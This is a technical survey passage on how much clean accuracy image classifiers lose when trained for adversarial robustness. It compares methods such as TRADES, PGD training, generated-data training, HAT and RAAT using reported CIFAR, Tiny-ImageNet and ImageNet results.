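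How test accuracy changes with more data is more informative than training error, but no experiment can use unlimited data. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that recent robust models have come closer to the accuracy of ordinary ones, but that a substantial difference remains, especially on CIFAR-100. A shortage of data could explain the larger difference on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. But many of its classes also resemble each other closely, and telling them apart may depend more on details that small perturbations can change.

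## How much accuracy robustness costs in practice

How much clean accuracy a network loses when trained for robustness depends largely on the training radius and, in methods such as TRADES, on how heavily the loss penalises predictions that change under attack. Raising either one lowers clean accuracy slightly at first and much more at higher values, so the amount of accuracy lost for a given gain in robustness varies.

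### Clean accuracy at larger training radii

In *MMA Training*, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.92% with ordinary training to 61.06% with PGD training at a radius of 20/255. The five successive increases of 4/255 in the radius lowered clean accuracy by 4.5, 5.3, 7.3, 9.0 and 7.8 points.

Addepalli and colleagues measured how much robustness networks gain in exchange for the accuracy they lose. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them at two perturbation limits, using AutoAttack for the smaller and GAMA-PGD, a strong 100-step gradient attack, for the larger.

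| Training method | Training radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255, AutoAttack (%) | Robust accuracy at 16/255, GAMA-PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| | 10/255 | 79.38 | 48.68 | 18.18 |
| | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 15.18 |
| | 12/255 | 80.27 | 45.13 | 16.18 |
| | 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 |
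| | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 |

With PGD training, raising the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 10/255 lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points for each 1/255, and raising it from 10/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points for each 1/255. Robust accuracy rose by 11 points against the larger attack but fell by 2.4 points against the smaller one. Anyone who expected attacks of only 8/255 would therefore have lost 16 points of clean accuracy without gaining any robustness.

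TRADES did worse on every measure when trained with the larger radius, even against attacks of 16/255. Training with a larger radius therefore does not guarantee more robustness, whatever the size of the attack.

Addepalli and colleagues tuned the networks trained below 16/255 to reach a clean accuracy of about 80%, so some of the differences between radii may come from settings other than the radius.

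Accuracy also depends on how training reaches a large radius. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* started from a network trained at 8/255, with 87% clean accuracy, and continued training at a larger radius. At 16/255, clean accuracy fell to 75% while accuracy under attacks of that size rose from 18% to 32%. At 32/255, clean accuracy was 33% and accuracy under attacks of that size was 16%.

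Addepalli and colleagues tried the same approach at 16/255 and got 72.04% clean accuracy and 23.01% accuracy under GAMA-PGD. Their PGD network trained at 16/255 throughout had 7 points lower clean accuracy and nearly 4 points higher robust accuracy. In another experiment, based on TRADES and AWP, they raised the radius gradually instead of fixing it at 16/255. This increased clean accuracy from 71.64% to 77.16% and lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 by only 1 point.

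The same radius can also be a stricter requirement on one dataset than on another. Addepalli and colleagues treat changes of up to 8/255 as imperceptible on CIFAR-10, but only up to 4/255 on SVHN, where many images have low contrast. In a high-contrast image, the object can remain recognisable under much larger changes.

### How TRADES divides robust error

TRADES makes the exchange between accuracy and robustness explicit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the identity

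$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across it. The network already misclassifies the images that make up the clean error, so an attacker doesn't need to change them.

Training cannot minimise these errors directly, because a count of mistakes does not change smoothly with the weights. TRADES replaces both with losses:

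$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\beta\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's output from its output on the clean image, and is weighted by β (1/λ in Zhang and colleagues' notation). The training attack searches for the altered image whose output differs most from the clean image's. It starts from a slightly noisy copy because the difference is at its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero. In PGD training, the attack instead searches for the altered image with the highest loss on the correct label.

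For two classes, the form of the objective follows from an upper bound. Let *f* be a single score whose sign gives the predicted class, and let φ(*z*) = max(0, 1 − *z*), which is one of the losses that the theorem allows. Then

$$\text{robust error}-\text{lowest possible clean error}\ \le\ \Delta_\phi+\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x'}\,\phi\big(\beta f(x)f(x')\big)\Big]$$

where Δ_φ is the classifier's average loss on clean inputs minus the lowest average loss that any classifier could have. If an attack changes the predicted class, *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x′*) have opposite signs, so their product is negative and φ is greater than 1. The last term is therefore at least as large as the share of inputs whose class an attack can change. Zhang and colleagues prove that no better bound of this kind holds for all data and classifiers. For image networks with many classes, they use cross-entropy and move β outside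 the loss, which they present as a heuristic.

The bound also counts images the network misclassified before the attack, which boundary error excludes. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes this as a problem with TRADES. The penalty pulls the outputs for a clean image and its attacked version together even when the network misclassifies the clean one, so part of the penalty serves to make mistakes more stable.

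Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two classes alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES approaches the first classifier as its weight β goes to zero and the second as β grows without limit.

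### What more weight on robustness costs

Zhang and colleagues trained a 34-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 using two values of the weight, with an attack limit of about 8/255. The table breaks down the errors they measured under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Weight β | Clean error (%) | Boundary error (%) | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.36 | 39.50 | 50.86 |
| 6 | 15.08 | 28.31 | 43.39 |

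Raising the weight added 3.7 points of clean error and removed 11.2 points of boundary error. Robust accuracy therefore rose by 7.5 points, and clean accuracy fell by about half a point for each point gained. An ordinary network of the same design had a clean error of 4.71%, which was 6.7 points lower than the error at the lower weight and 10.4 points lower than at the higher one.

Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.3 points. AutoAttack was more effective, reducing the published TRADES network's robust accuracy to 53.08%, compared with 56.61% under 20-step PGD.

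A longer series with the smaller ResNet-18 shows how the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy changes. The last column gives the clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained since the row above.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD (%) | Clean points lost per robust point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 0.2 |
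| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 3.0 |

The clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained rose about nineteenfold over the series, calculated before rounding. The last figure is uncertain because the robust accuracy gain of 0.39 points is about as large as the reported variation, but the general pattern is clear. On MNIST, however, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

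Other training details can also change how much clean accuracy is lost. When Yang and colleagues raised the weight β from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by only half a point and robust accuracy rose by about 5 points. Their network lost less clean accuracy than Zhang and colleagues' because it started almost 4 points lower at β = 1. At β = 6, the two were nearly equal.

### Wider networks at a fixed weight

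The best weight depends on the size of the network. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained 34-layer residual networks of three widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. They measured clean accuracy, robust accuracy and perturbation stability, which is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under attack, whether or not it is correct. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its predicted class is both correct and stable.

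The width factor in the table multiplies the number of channels in each layer. The last column is the robust accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. All robustness figures are for 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Weight β | Width factor | Clean accuracy (%) | Stability (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Correct answers that survived the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 62.7 |
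| | 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 64.5 |
| | 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 63.8 |
| 18 | 1 | 70.13 | 74.63 | 47.02 | 67.0 |
| | 5 | 79.97 | 73.77 | 55.43 | 69.3 |
| | 10 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 | 68.6 |

At a weight of 6, the widest network was almost 9 points more accurate on clean images than the narrowest one but 2 points less stable. Its robust accuracy was no better than that of the network half as wide. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks need a larger weight. Of the weights they tried, the best for robust accuracy were 9 at width factor 1, 12 at factor 5 and 18 at factor 10.

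Raising the weight from 6 to 18 was also a much better trade-off for wide networks than for narrow ones. The widest network lost 2.7 points of clean accuracy and gained 2.3 points of robust accuracy, while the narrowest lost 6.1 points of clean accuracy and became slightly less robust.

The evidence that width itself makes TRADES networks less stable is weaker than it looks. About nine in ten of these networks' wrong answers also counted as stable, probably because an attack that pushes an image away from its correct class tends to reinforce a wrong answer. The narrowest network makes the most mistakes, which raises its stability. The share of correctly classified images that survived the attack was slightly higher in the widest network than in the narrowest, at both weights. This comparison is also imperfect, because the wider network classifies some of the harder images correctly, and those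 may be easier to attack.

Under PGD training, the share did fall with width, from 62.1% to 58.5%. Wu and colleagues also found that the loss could change more steeply near an image in wider networks. They proved an upper limit on this steepness that grows with the square root of width times depth, for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The steepness itself need not rise with this limit.

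Their results for PGD training also suggest that the standard recipe can leave a network less robust than it could be. They added an adjustable weight to the difference between the loss on attacked images and the loss on clean ones, so that a weight of 1 gives standard PGD training. Raising the weight to 2 increased the widest network's robust accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78% and lowered its clean accuracy only slightly, from 85.62% to 85.41%. With the same change, the narrowest network lost 7.6 points of clean accuracy and gained no robustness.

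Researchers often set the robustness weight on a small network because tuning it on a wide one takes a lot of computing time. Wu and colleagues spent 192 GPU hours testing six weights on their widest network. They also trained a network of the same width with a method that adjusts the weight automatically, and the weight settled at about 16. This network kept 54.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.7 points more than the original TRADES network.

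### The cost across 186 published models

*VanillaBench*, a preprint by Niklas Bunzel, estimates the accuracy loss for 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard by comparing each one's clean accuracy with that of several ordinary models. Averaging over this many models shows how large the loss usually is, which results for individual methods do not. The table gives averages, with losses in percentage points.

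| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) | Cost against the best ordinary model | Cost against the median ordinary model | Cost against a matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
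| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

These averages cover models from 2018 to 2024, including many that are no longer competitive. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit are on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, about half the average gap for all 98 models. The same gap for the ten most robust models is 21.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet.

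The most robust models on the leaderboard are also more accurate than average on clean data, although raising the perturbation radius or the weight on the robustness loss usually lowers a single network's clean accuracy. Both patterns can hold because leaderboard models also differ in size, training data and method. A better method can improve both clean and robust accuracy, but its users still have to choose how to balance the two.

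On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. The best ordinary model also improved, from 87.54% to 91.00%, so the difference shrank from 25 points to about 14. On CIFAR-10 it shrank from 12.4 to 8.1 points over the same period, though not steadily.

The most robust model in each category uses a 2024 method called MeanSparse:

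| Dataset and attack limit | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) | Cost against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 21.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 12.2 |

The newest RobustBench model in the comparison dates from 2024, so these figures may not reflect the best results possible in 2026.

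### Why the baseline changes the answer

The best ordinary model usually differs from a robust one in more than its training objective. It may have a newer architecture, more parameters or a large additional training set. On ImageNet, the average robust model is 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model but only 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary model with the same architecture. More than half of the 17.9-point gap therefore comes from differences in architecture and training recipe.

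The choice of ordinary model for comparison affects the ratio of error rates even more than the gap in accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of clean test images. That is about 13 times the error rate of the best ordinary model (0.5%), but only 1.6 times that of an ordinary 28-layer wide residual network (4.0%).

Someone deciding whether to deploy a robust model should compare it with the best ordinary model they could use instead. A researcher measuring the effect of adversarial training itself needs an ordinary model with the same architecture, data and training schedule. The matched comparison in *VanillaBench* controls only for architecture, often roughly. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used additional training data, which probably makes the accuracy loss from adversarial training look smaller than it is. For ImageNet, Bunzel also uses the ordinary models'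 accuracies from the original training recipes, although improved recipes exist for the same architectures. This lowers the baseline and so the estimated loss.

*VanillaBench* also compares robust models with ordinary ones labelled as using no extra data. But the best accuracy in all four categories is the same whether or not the comparison is limited to these models, so the labels may be unreliable. Bunzel acknowledges that they can miss some forms of extra training.

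### Errors in the matched baselines

Of the 184 architecture matches, 94 are proxies, where the ordinary accuracy comes from a related architecture. All 94 are in the CIFAR categories. For a 70-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the proxy is a 40-layer network with 95.34% accuracy. That is lower than the 96.0% listed for a 28-layer network, so the estimated accuracy loss for the 70-layer network is probably too small. This may also explain why the most robust ℓ2 model appears slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

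On CIFAR-100, a proxy seems to have the opposite effect. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and *VanillaBench* puts it 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That baseline must be 95.34%, which is exactly the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Using that figure for CIFAR-100 is almost certainly a mistake, since an ordinary 28-layer wide residual network is listed at only 80.75% there. Against that network, the gap would be 5.6 points.

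The average matched accuracy drop of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 is therefore probably too high. Using only exact matches lowers it to 14.0 points, but just 10 of the 38 models have an exact match. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, using only exact matches raises the drop from 7.6 to 7.9 points. On ImageNet, every match is exact.

Some figure captions also contradict the tables. One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.49%. The numbers here come from the tables and the main text. The comparison with the best ordinary model does not depend on the proxies, so its results are more reliable, though it measures something different.

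### Tiny-ImageNet has no comparable figure

*VanillaBench* does not cover Tiny-ImageNet, and results from separate papers are hard to combine. Wen and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 6.1 points, depending on the training radius, with a 50-layer wide residual network and a ten-step training attack. *RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) uses the smaller ResNet-18 and compares methods designed to make adversarial training faster, many of which use only one or two attack steps. A difference in clean accuracy between the two papers could come from the network, the training attack or both.

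The choice of checkpoint can matter just as much. In Liu and Ojha's CIFAR-10 results, one-step training from a random start had a clean accuracy of 73.81% at its best checkpoint and 83.82% at the end of training. With PGD training, the figures were 82.65% and 82.32%. A comparison between two papers can therefore be off by 10 points if one reports the best checkpoint and the other reports the last.

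Zhang and colleagues used TRADES to win the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, a Tiny-ImageNet competition with about 2,000 submissions. The organisers ranked models by the average ℓ2 size of the smallest image change that fooled them, and the winning model's average was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's. The ranking does not measure accuracy at a fixed attack limit or compare the models with an ordinary network.

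### Leaderboards show the cost but not the gap

RobustBench lists each model's clean and robust test accuracy, its architecture and whether it used additional data, but *VanillaBench* mentions no training accuracy among the listed results. Training accuracy is needed to calculate the error gap, which is test error minus training error. The leading CIFAR-10 model has a clean test error of 6.4%. Its error gap is 6.4 points if it classifies every training image correctly but only 2.4 points if it misclassifies 4% of them, although the accuracy lost to robustness is the same in both cases.

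## Methods that reduce the cost

Additional training images have raised clean and robust accuracy together, often by several points each. New training objectives have mostly added a point or two. A network that adjusts to the strength of the attack has the largest recently claimed gain, but its advantage disappears under AutoAttack.

### Unlabelled images with guessed labels

Robust training needs more images than ordinary training, but most of the extra ones can do without human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. In its full form, their robust self-training goes like this:

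1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use its answers to label a large set of other images.
3. Train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss.

An ordinary network is good enough for step 2 because the images at that stage are unperturbed. For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 comes from. Each robust accuracy below is the lowest across several gradient attacks of size 8/255.

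| Training on CIFAR-10 | Extra photographs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0 |
| TRADES | None | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7 | 62.5 |

The ordinary network in the first row is a fair baseline because it used the same extra photographs. The robust network was 6.7 points less accurate than this baseline on clean images. Without extra photographs, the TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues was 10.4 points less accurate than an ordinary one. The extra photographs raised the robust network's clean accuracy by almost 5 points and the ordinary network's by only about 1.

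These figures predate AutoAttack, so the 62.5% is probably somewhat too high.

In two studies, extra training images improved robustness almost as much without human labels as with them. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra images and gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy. Restoring the true labels added at most 1 point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

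### Why more images can raise both accuracies

Guessed labels work even if many of them are wrong, as Carmon and colleagues proved in the bell-curve model of Schmidt and colleagues. Each input there is *xᵢ* = *yᵢμ* + *ξᵢ*, where *μ* is the pattern to learn and *ξᵢ* is noise. Averaging *ñ* inputs, each multiplied by its guessed label *ỹᵢ*, gives the weights

$$\hat\theta=\Big(\frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i y_i\Big)\mu+\frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i\,\xi_i$$

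If two thirds of the guesses are right, the bracket equals 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Wrong labels shrink the pattern without changing its direction, and a linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction. The noise in the second term shrinks as the number of images grows.

There therefore only need to be enough labelled images to train a mediocre ordinary classifier. Unlabelled images can supply the rest of the data needed for robustness, up to a constant factor. The constant in the proof is 72 times as large as the one for labelled images, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an unlabelled image is as useful as a labelled one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a model of the same kind.

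Irrelevant images make the method less efficient. If half of the unlabelled inputs contain only noise, the method in theory needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many unlabelled inputs in total.

The model explains the gain in robust accuracy, but the linear regression example of Raghunathan and colleagues is more helpful for clean accuracy. In that example, adding one correct data point raised the clean error because it revealed only the sum of two weights, whose true values are 1 and 0. If the learner also gets the input (0, 1, 0) with its correct output, 0, it can determine both weights and the error falls to zero. The first added point therefore no longer does harm in the larger training set.

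Yu and colleagues found that unlabelled images lowered the bias of adversarially trained networks, which fits this explanation. But more images can only remove the accuracy loss that comes from a small sample, and cannot help if an attack destroys information that the classifier needs.

### Images from diffusion models

Generated images have largely replaced collected ones in this role. Wang, Pang and colleagues, whose generated images stopped robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, also compared an older type of diffusion model with a newer one. The table shows results under AutoAttack at 8/255 for wide residual networks with 28 or 70 layers. Other researchers produced the results for the older model and for training without generated images.

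| Dataset and network | Generated images | Passes | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | 1 million, older model | 400 | 88.10 | 61.51 |
| | 1 million, newer model | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| | 50 million, newer model | 1,600 | 92.27 | 67.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 70 layers | None | 200 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| | 50 million, newer model | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
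| CIFAR-100, 28 layers | 1 million, older model | 400 | 62.08 | 31.40 |
| | 1 million, newer model | 400 | 68.06 | 35.65 |
| | 50 million, newer model | 1,600 | 72.58 | 38.83 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 28 layers | None | 400 | 51.56 | 21.56 |
| | 1 million, newer model trained on Tiny-ImageNet | 400 | 53.62 | 23.40 |
| | 1 million, newer model trained on ImageNet | 400 | 65.19 | 31.30 |

The fairest comparison on each CIFAR dataset is between the two rows with one million images, which share the network, batch size and number of passes. With the newer images, clean accuracy was 3 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 6 points higher on CIFAR-100, and robust accuracy was also higher. The loss function also differed, so the images may not account for all of the gains. The gains are far larger than chance would produce, since accuracy varied by only about 0.15 points over five runs on CIFAR-10.

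The rows with 50 million generated images reflect the effects of both more data and more computation. The 70-layer network trained for 2,000 passes, ten times as many as the network trained without generated images. Its gains of 8 points in clean accuracy and 13.6 points in robust accuracy are therefore an upper estimate of what the images contributed.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the gain from generated images depends heavily on the diffusion model's training data. Images from a model trained only on Tiny-ImageNet added 2 points of clean accuracy, while images from one trained on the full ImageNet added almost 14. Most of the larger gain probably comes from the many additional photographs the second model was trained on, so describing its use as training without extra data would be misleading.

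The table includes only robust networks, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary network would have gained from the same images. Clean accuracies have come closer to ordinary levels, but measuring the remaining gap requires an ordinary network that was also trained on generated images.

The 2023 results are no longer the best, since MeanSparse surpassed them the following year.

### Attacked images that change class

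More data and larger networks cannot raise robust accuracy to 100% if attacks change the true class of some images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) combines a human evaluation with scaling laws, which predict how performance grows with training resources. In the evaluation, people no longer recognised the original class in some attacked images.

The usual test still counts the original label as the only right answer. If people saw 5% of the attacked images as a different class, a classifier that always agreed with people would score at most 95%, and a classifier could score higher only by giving answers that look wrong to people.

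Addepalli and colleagues argued that, for attacks of 16/255, training on images that have been changed enough to look like another class lowers clean accuracy. If the original image was ambiguous, a much smaller change may be enough to have this effect on its appearance.

### Margins larger than robustness needs

A network only has to keep its decision boundary just beyond the attack limit. Pushing the boundary further from one class may place it among clean images of another. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) suggests that such excess margins may explain the loss of clean accuracy, and finds more of them as the training radius grows.

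Excess margins can lower test accuracy without raising training error. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes how this happens when a method overestimates the margin around a training image. The boundary moves far from that image, so the network still classifies it correctly but misclassifies new images from the other side of the boundary. The gap between training and test error grows by the amount of test accuracy lost.

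HAT, a 2022 method by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, limits the margin with "helper examples". According to Yang, Kong and Kim, who review it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, HAT takes the attacked image *x′* and goes twice as far in the same direction:

$$x_{\text{helper}}=x+2\,(x'-x)$$

HAT labels the helper with whatever class an ordinary network gives to the attacked version, *x′*, and adds the cross-entropy loss on the helper to the TRADES loss. Suppose *x* shows a cat, and an ordinary network classifies *x′* as a dog. The TRADES loss keeps *x′* on the cat side of the boundary, while the added loss pushes the helper, which is twice as far from *x* in the same direction, to the dog side. The boundary along this line should then lie between one and two times the attack's distance from *x*, whereas TRADES alone sets no outer limit.

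Hameed and Buesser (2022) point out in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* that several methods for reducing robust overfitting further lower clean accuracy. Adding helper examples to those methods raised clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether training should impose weaker or stronger robustness requirements on images near the boundary. HAT imposes weaker ones, but Yang, Kong and Kim increase the TRADES penalty for images that are easy to attack, and report higher clean and robust accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected results for both approaches in *Robust Alignment*, and the table shows some of them for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

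| Method | Treatment of images near the boundary | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Same as other images | 56.56 | 25.02 |
| GAIRAT | More weight | 58.43 | 17.54 |
| MAIL | More weight | 60.74 | 22.44 |
| MMA | Weaker attacks | 60.60 | 18.40 |
| HAT | Helper examples | 59.19 | 23.75 |

All four special methods have higher clean accuracy than PGD training and lower robust accuracy. HAT gained 2.6 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.3 points of robust accuracy, a better trade-off than GAIRAT's gain of 1.9 and loss of 7.5. The figures come from different papers, so small differences mean little, but the pattern doesn't show a clear advantage for either approach. The trade-off also looks much like the one a smaller training radius would bring.

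Pang and colleagues (2022) redefined robust error so that a network need not give the same output throughout the box around an image. Their 28-layer network, trained with one million older generated images, reached 88.10% clean and 61.51% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An earlier network of the same design, also trained with a million generated images, reached 87.33% and 60.73% after twice as many passes. On CIFAR-100, however, the earlier network was slightly better on both measures. Wang, Pang and colleagues later achieved a much larger improvement by using newer generated images with the standard TRADES loss.

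### Robust Alignment

*Robust Alignment* bases its method, RAAT, on an experiment that tested which training images need a strong attack. Wang, Ye and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the correctly classified training images that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make the model misclassify. When they weakened the training attack on these images to 0.8/255 or removed it, robust accuracy barely changed, and the weak attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

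They suspect that a full-strength attack on a boundary image makes the decision boundary more complicated without teaching the network anything that carries over to new images. RAAT therefore attacks those images weakly and adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{CE}\big(p(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb 1[f(x)=y]\;\mathrm{JS}\Big(p\big(\beta x_1'+(1-\beta)x_2'\big),\ \beta\,p(x_1)+(1-\beta)\,p(x_2)\Big)$$

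$$\tilde x=\begin{cases}x'' \ (\text{attack of } 0.8/255) & \text{if } f(x'')\ne y\\ x' \ (\text{attack of } 8/255) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In this formula, *p* is the network's list of class probabilities, *f* is the class it predicts and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The images *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two randomly cropped or mirrored copies of *x*, and *x*₁′ and *x*₂′ are their attacked versions. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. The blending weight β is random, and λ is 1. The factor 𝟙[*f*(*x*) = *y*] removes the second term for images that the network already misclassifies.

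The second term blends the two attacked copies and trains the network so that its output on the blend matches the same blend of its outputs on the clean copies. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one clean copy and 0.7 on the other, the target for an equal blend is 0.8. PGD training would instead push the probability towards 1 on every attacked image. RAAT lets the output change gradually, as long as the predicted class stays the same.

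The comparison with PGD training is well matched because both methods used the same code, no extra data and three runs. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Network | PGD clean (%) | RAAT clean (%) | PGD robust (%) | RAAT robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 82.92 | 83.69 | 46.74 | 47.94 |
| | Wide ResNet | 87.49 | 87.54 | 50.96 | 51.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 56.56 | 58.53 | 25.02 | 25.65 |
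| | Wide ResNet | 59.95 | 59.89 | 27.27 | 27.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 46.32 | 46.77 | 17.07 | 17.88 |
| | Wide ResNet | 47.79 | 49.32 | 20.00 | 21.30 |

RAAT raised robust accuracy over PGD training by 0.5 to 1.3 points in every row, while clean accuracy rose by up to 2 points or stayed about the same. Some of the gain may come from an older method, Cons-AT, which trains the model to give similar outputs on two attacked copies of an image. Cons-AT reached 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and RAAT's lead over it is within the variation between runs.

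The loss of accuracy remains large. RAAT's wide network on CIFAR-10 is still about 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary 28-layer network in *VanillaBench*. RAAT also attacks two copies of each image in addition to running the weak attack, so its small gains take more computation than PGD training. The comparison lists only test accuracies, so it does not show whether training error or the gap between training and test error changed.

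Wang, Ye and colleagues also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger existing method. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. Based on averages of the two accuracies, they call this the best combination so far for that type of network. PGD training with averaged weights had higher clean accuracy (83.50%) but lower robust accuracy (49.89%). Which method is preferable depends on how likely attacks are.

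### Mixing two networks

Another way to recover clean accuracy is to combine an ordinary network with a robust one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, mixes the class probabilities of two such networks. With a weight *w* on the robust network, the mixture is

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=w\,p_{\text{robust}}(x)+(1-w)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(x)$$

Suppose there are two classes and *w* = 0.7. If the ordinary network favours the correct class by 0.9 on a clean image and the robust one favours the wrong class by 0.3, the mixture favours the correct class by 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the ordinary network corrects the robust one's mistake. Under attack, the ordinary network may be completely wrong, which contributes −0.3. If the robust network favours the correct class by 0.5, it contributes 0.35, and the mixture is still right.

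Mixing a robust network with a standard one only works if the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. MixedNUTS adjusts the robust network's scores before mixing to increase that difference. There is some evidence that the difference exists before adjustment, since the robust network in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* was usually more confident in its correct answers, even under attack.

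A mixture runs two networks on every image, so a fair comparison would give a single robust network the same amount of computation. The test must also attack the mixture as a whole, because an attack designed for only one network could fail on images where a joint attack would succeed.

### Separate settings for clean and attacked images

AdvProp, published in 2020, uses adversarial examples to improve clean accuracy rather than robustness. It trains one network on clean and attacked images but keeps separate batch normalisation statistics for each, because the two produce different signals inside the network and shared statistics would fit neither well. In ordinary use the network runs with the clean statistics, and this raised clean accuracy. Training on adversarial examples therefore doesn't have to lower clean accuracy, but AdvProp doesn't produce a network that is both accurate and robust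 with the same settings.

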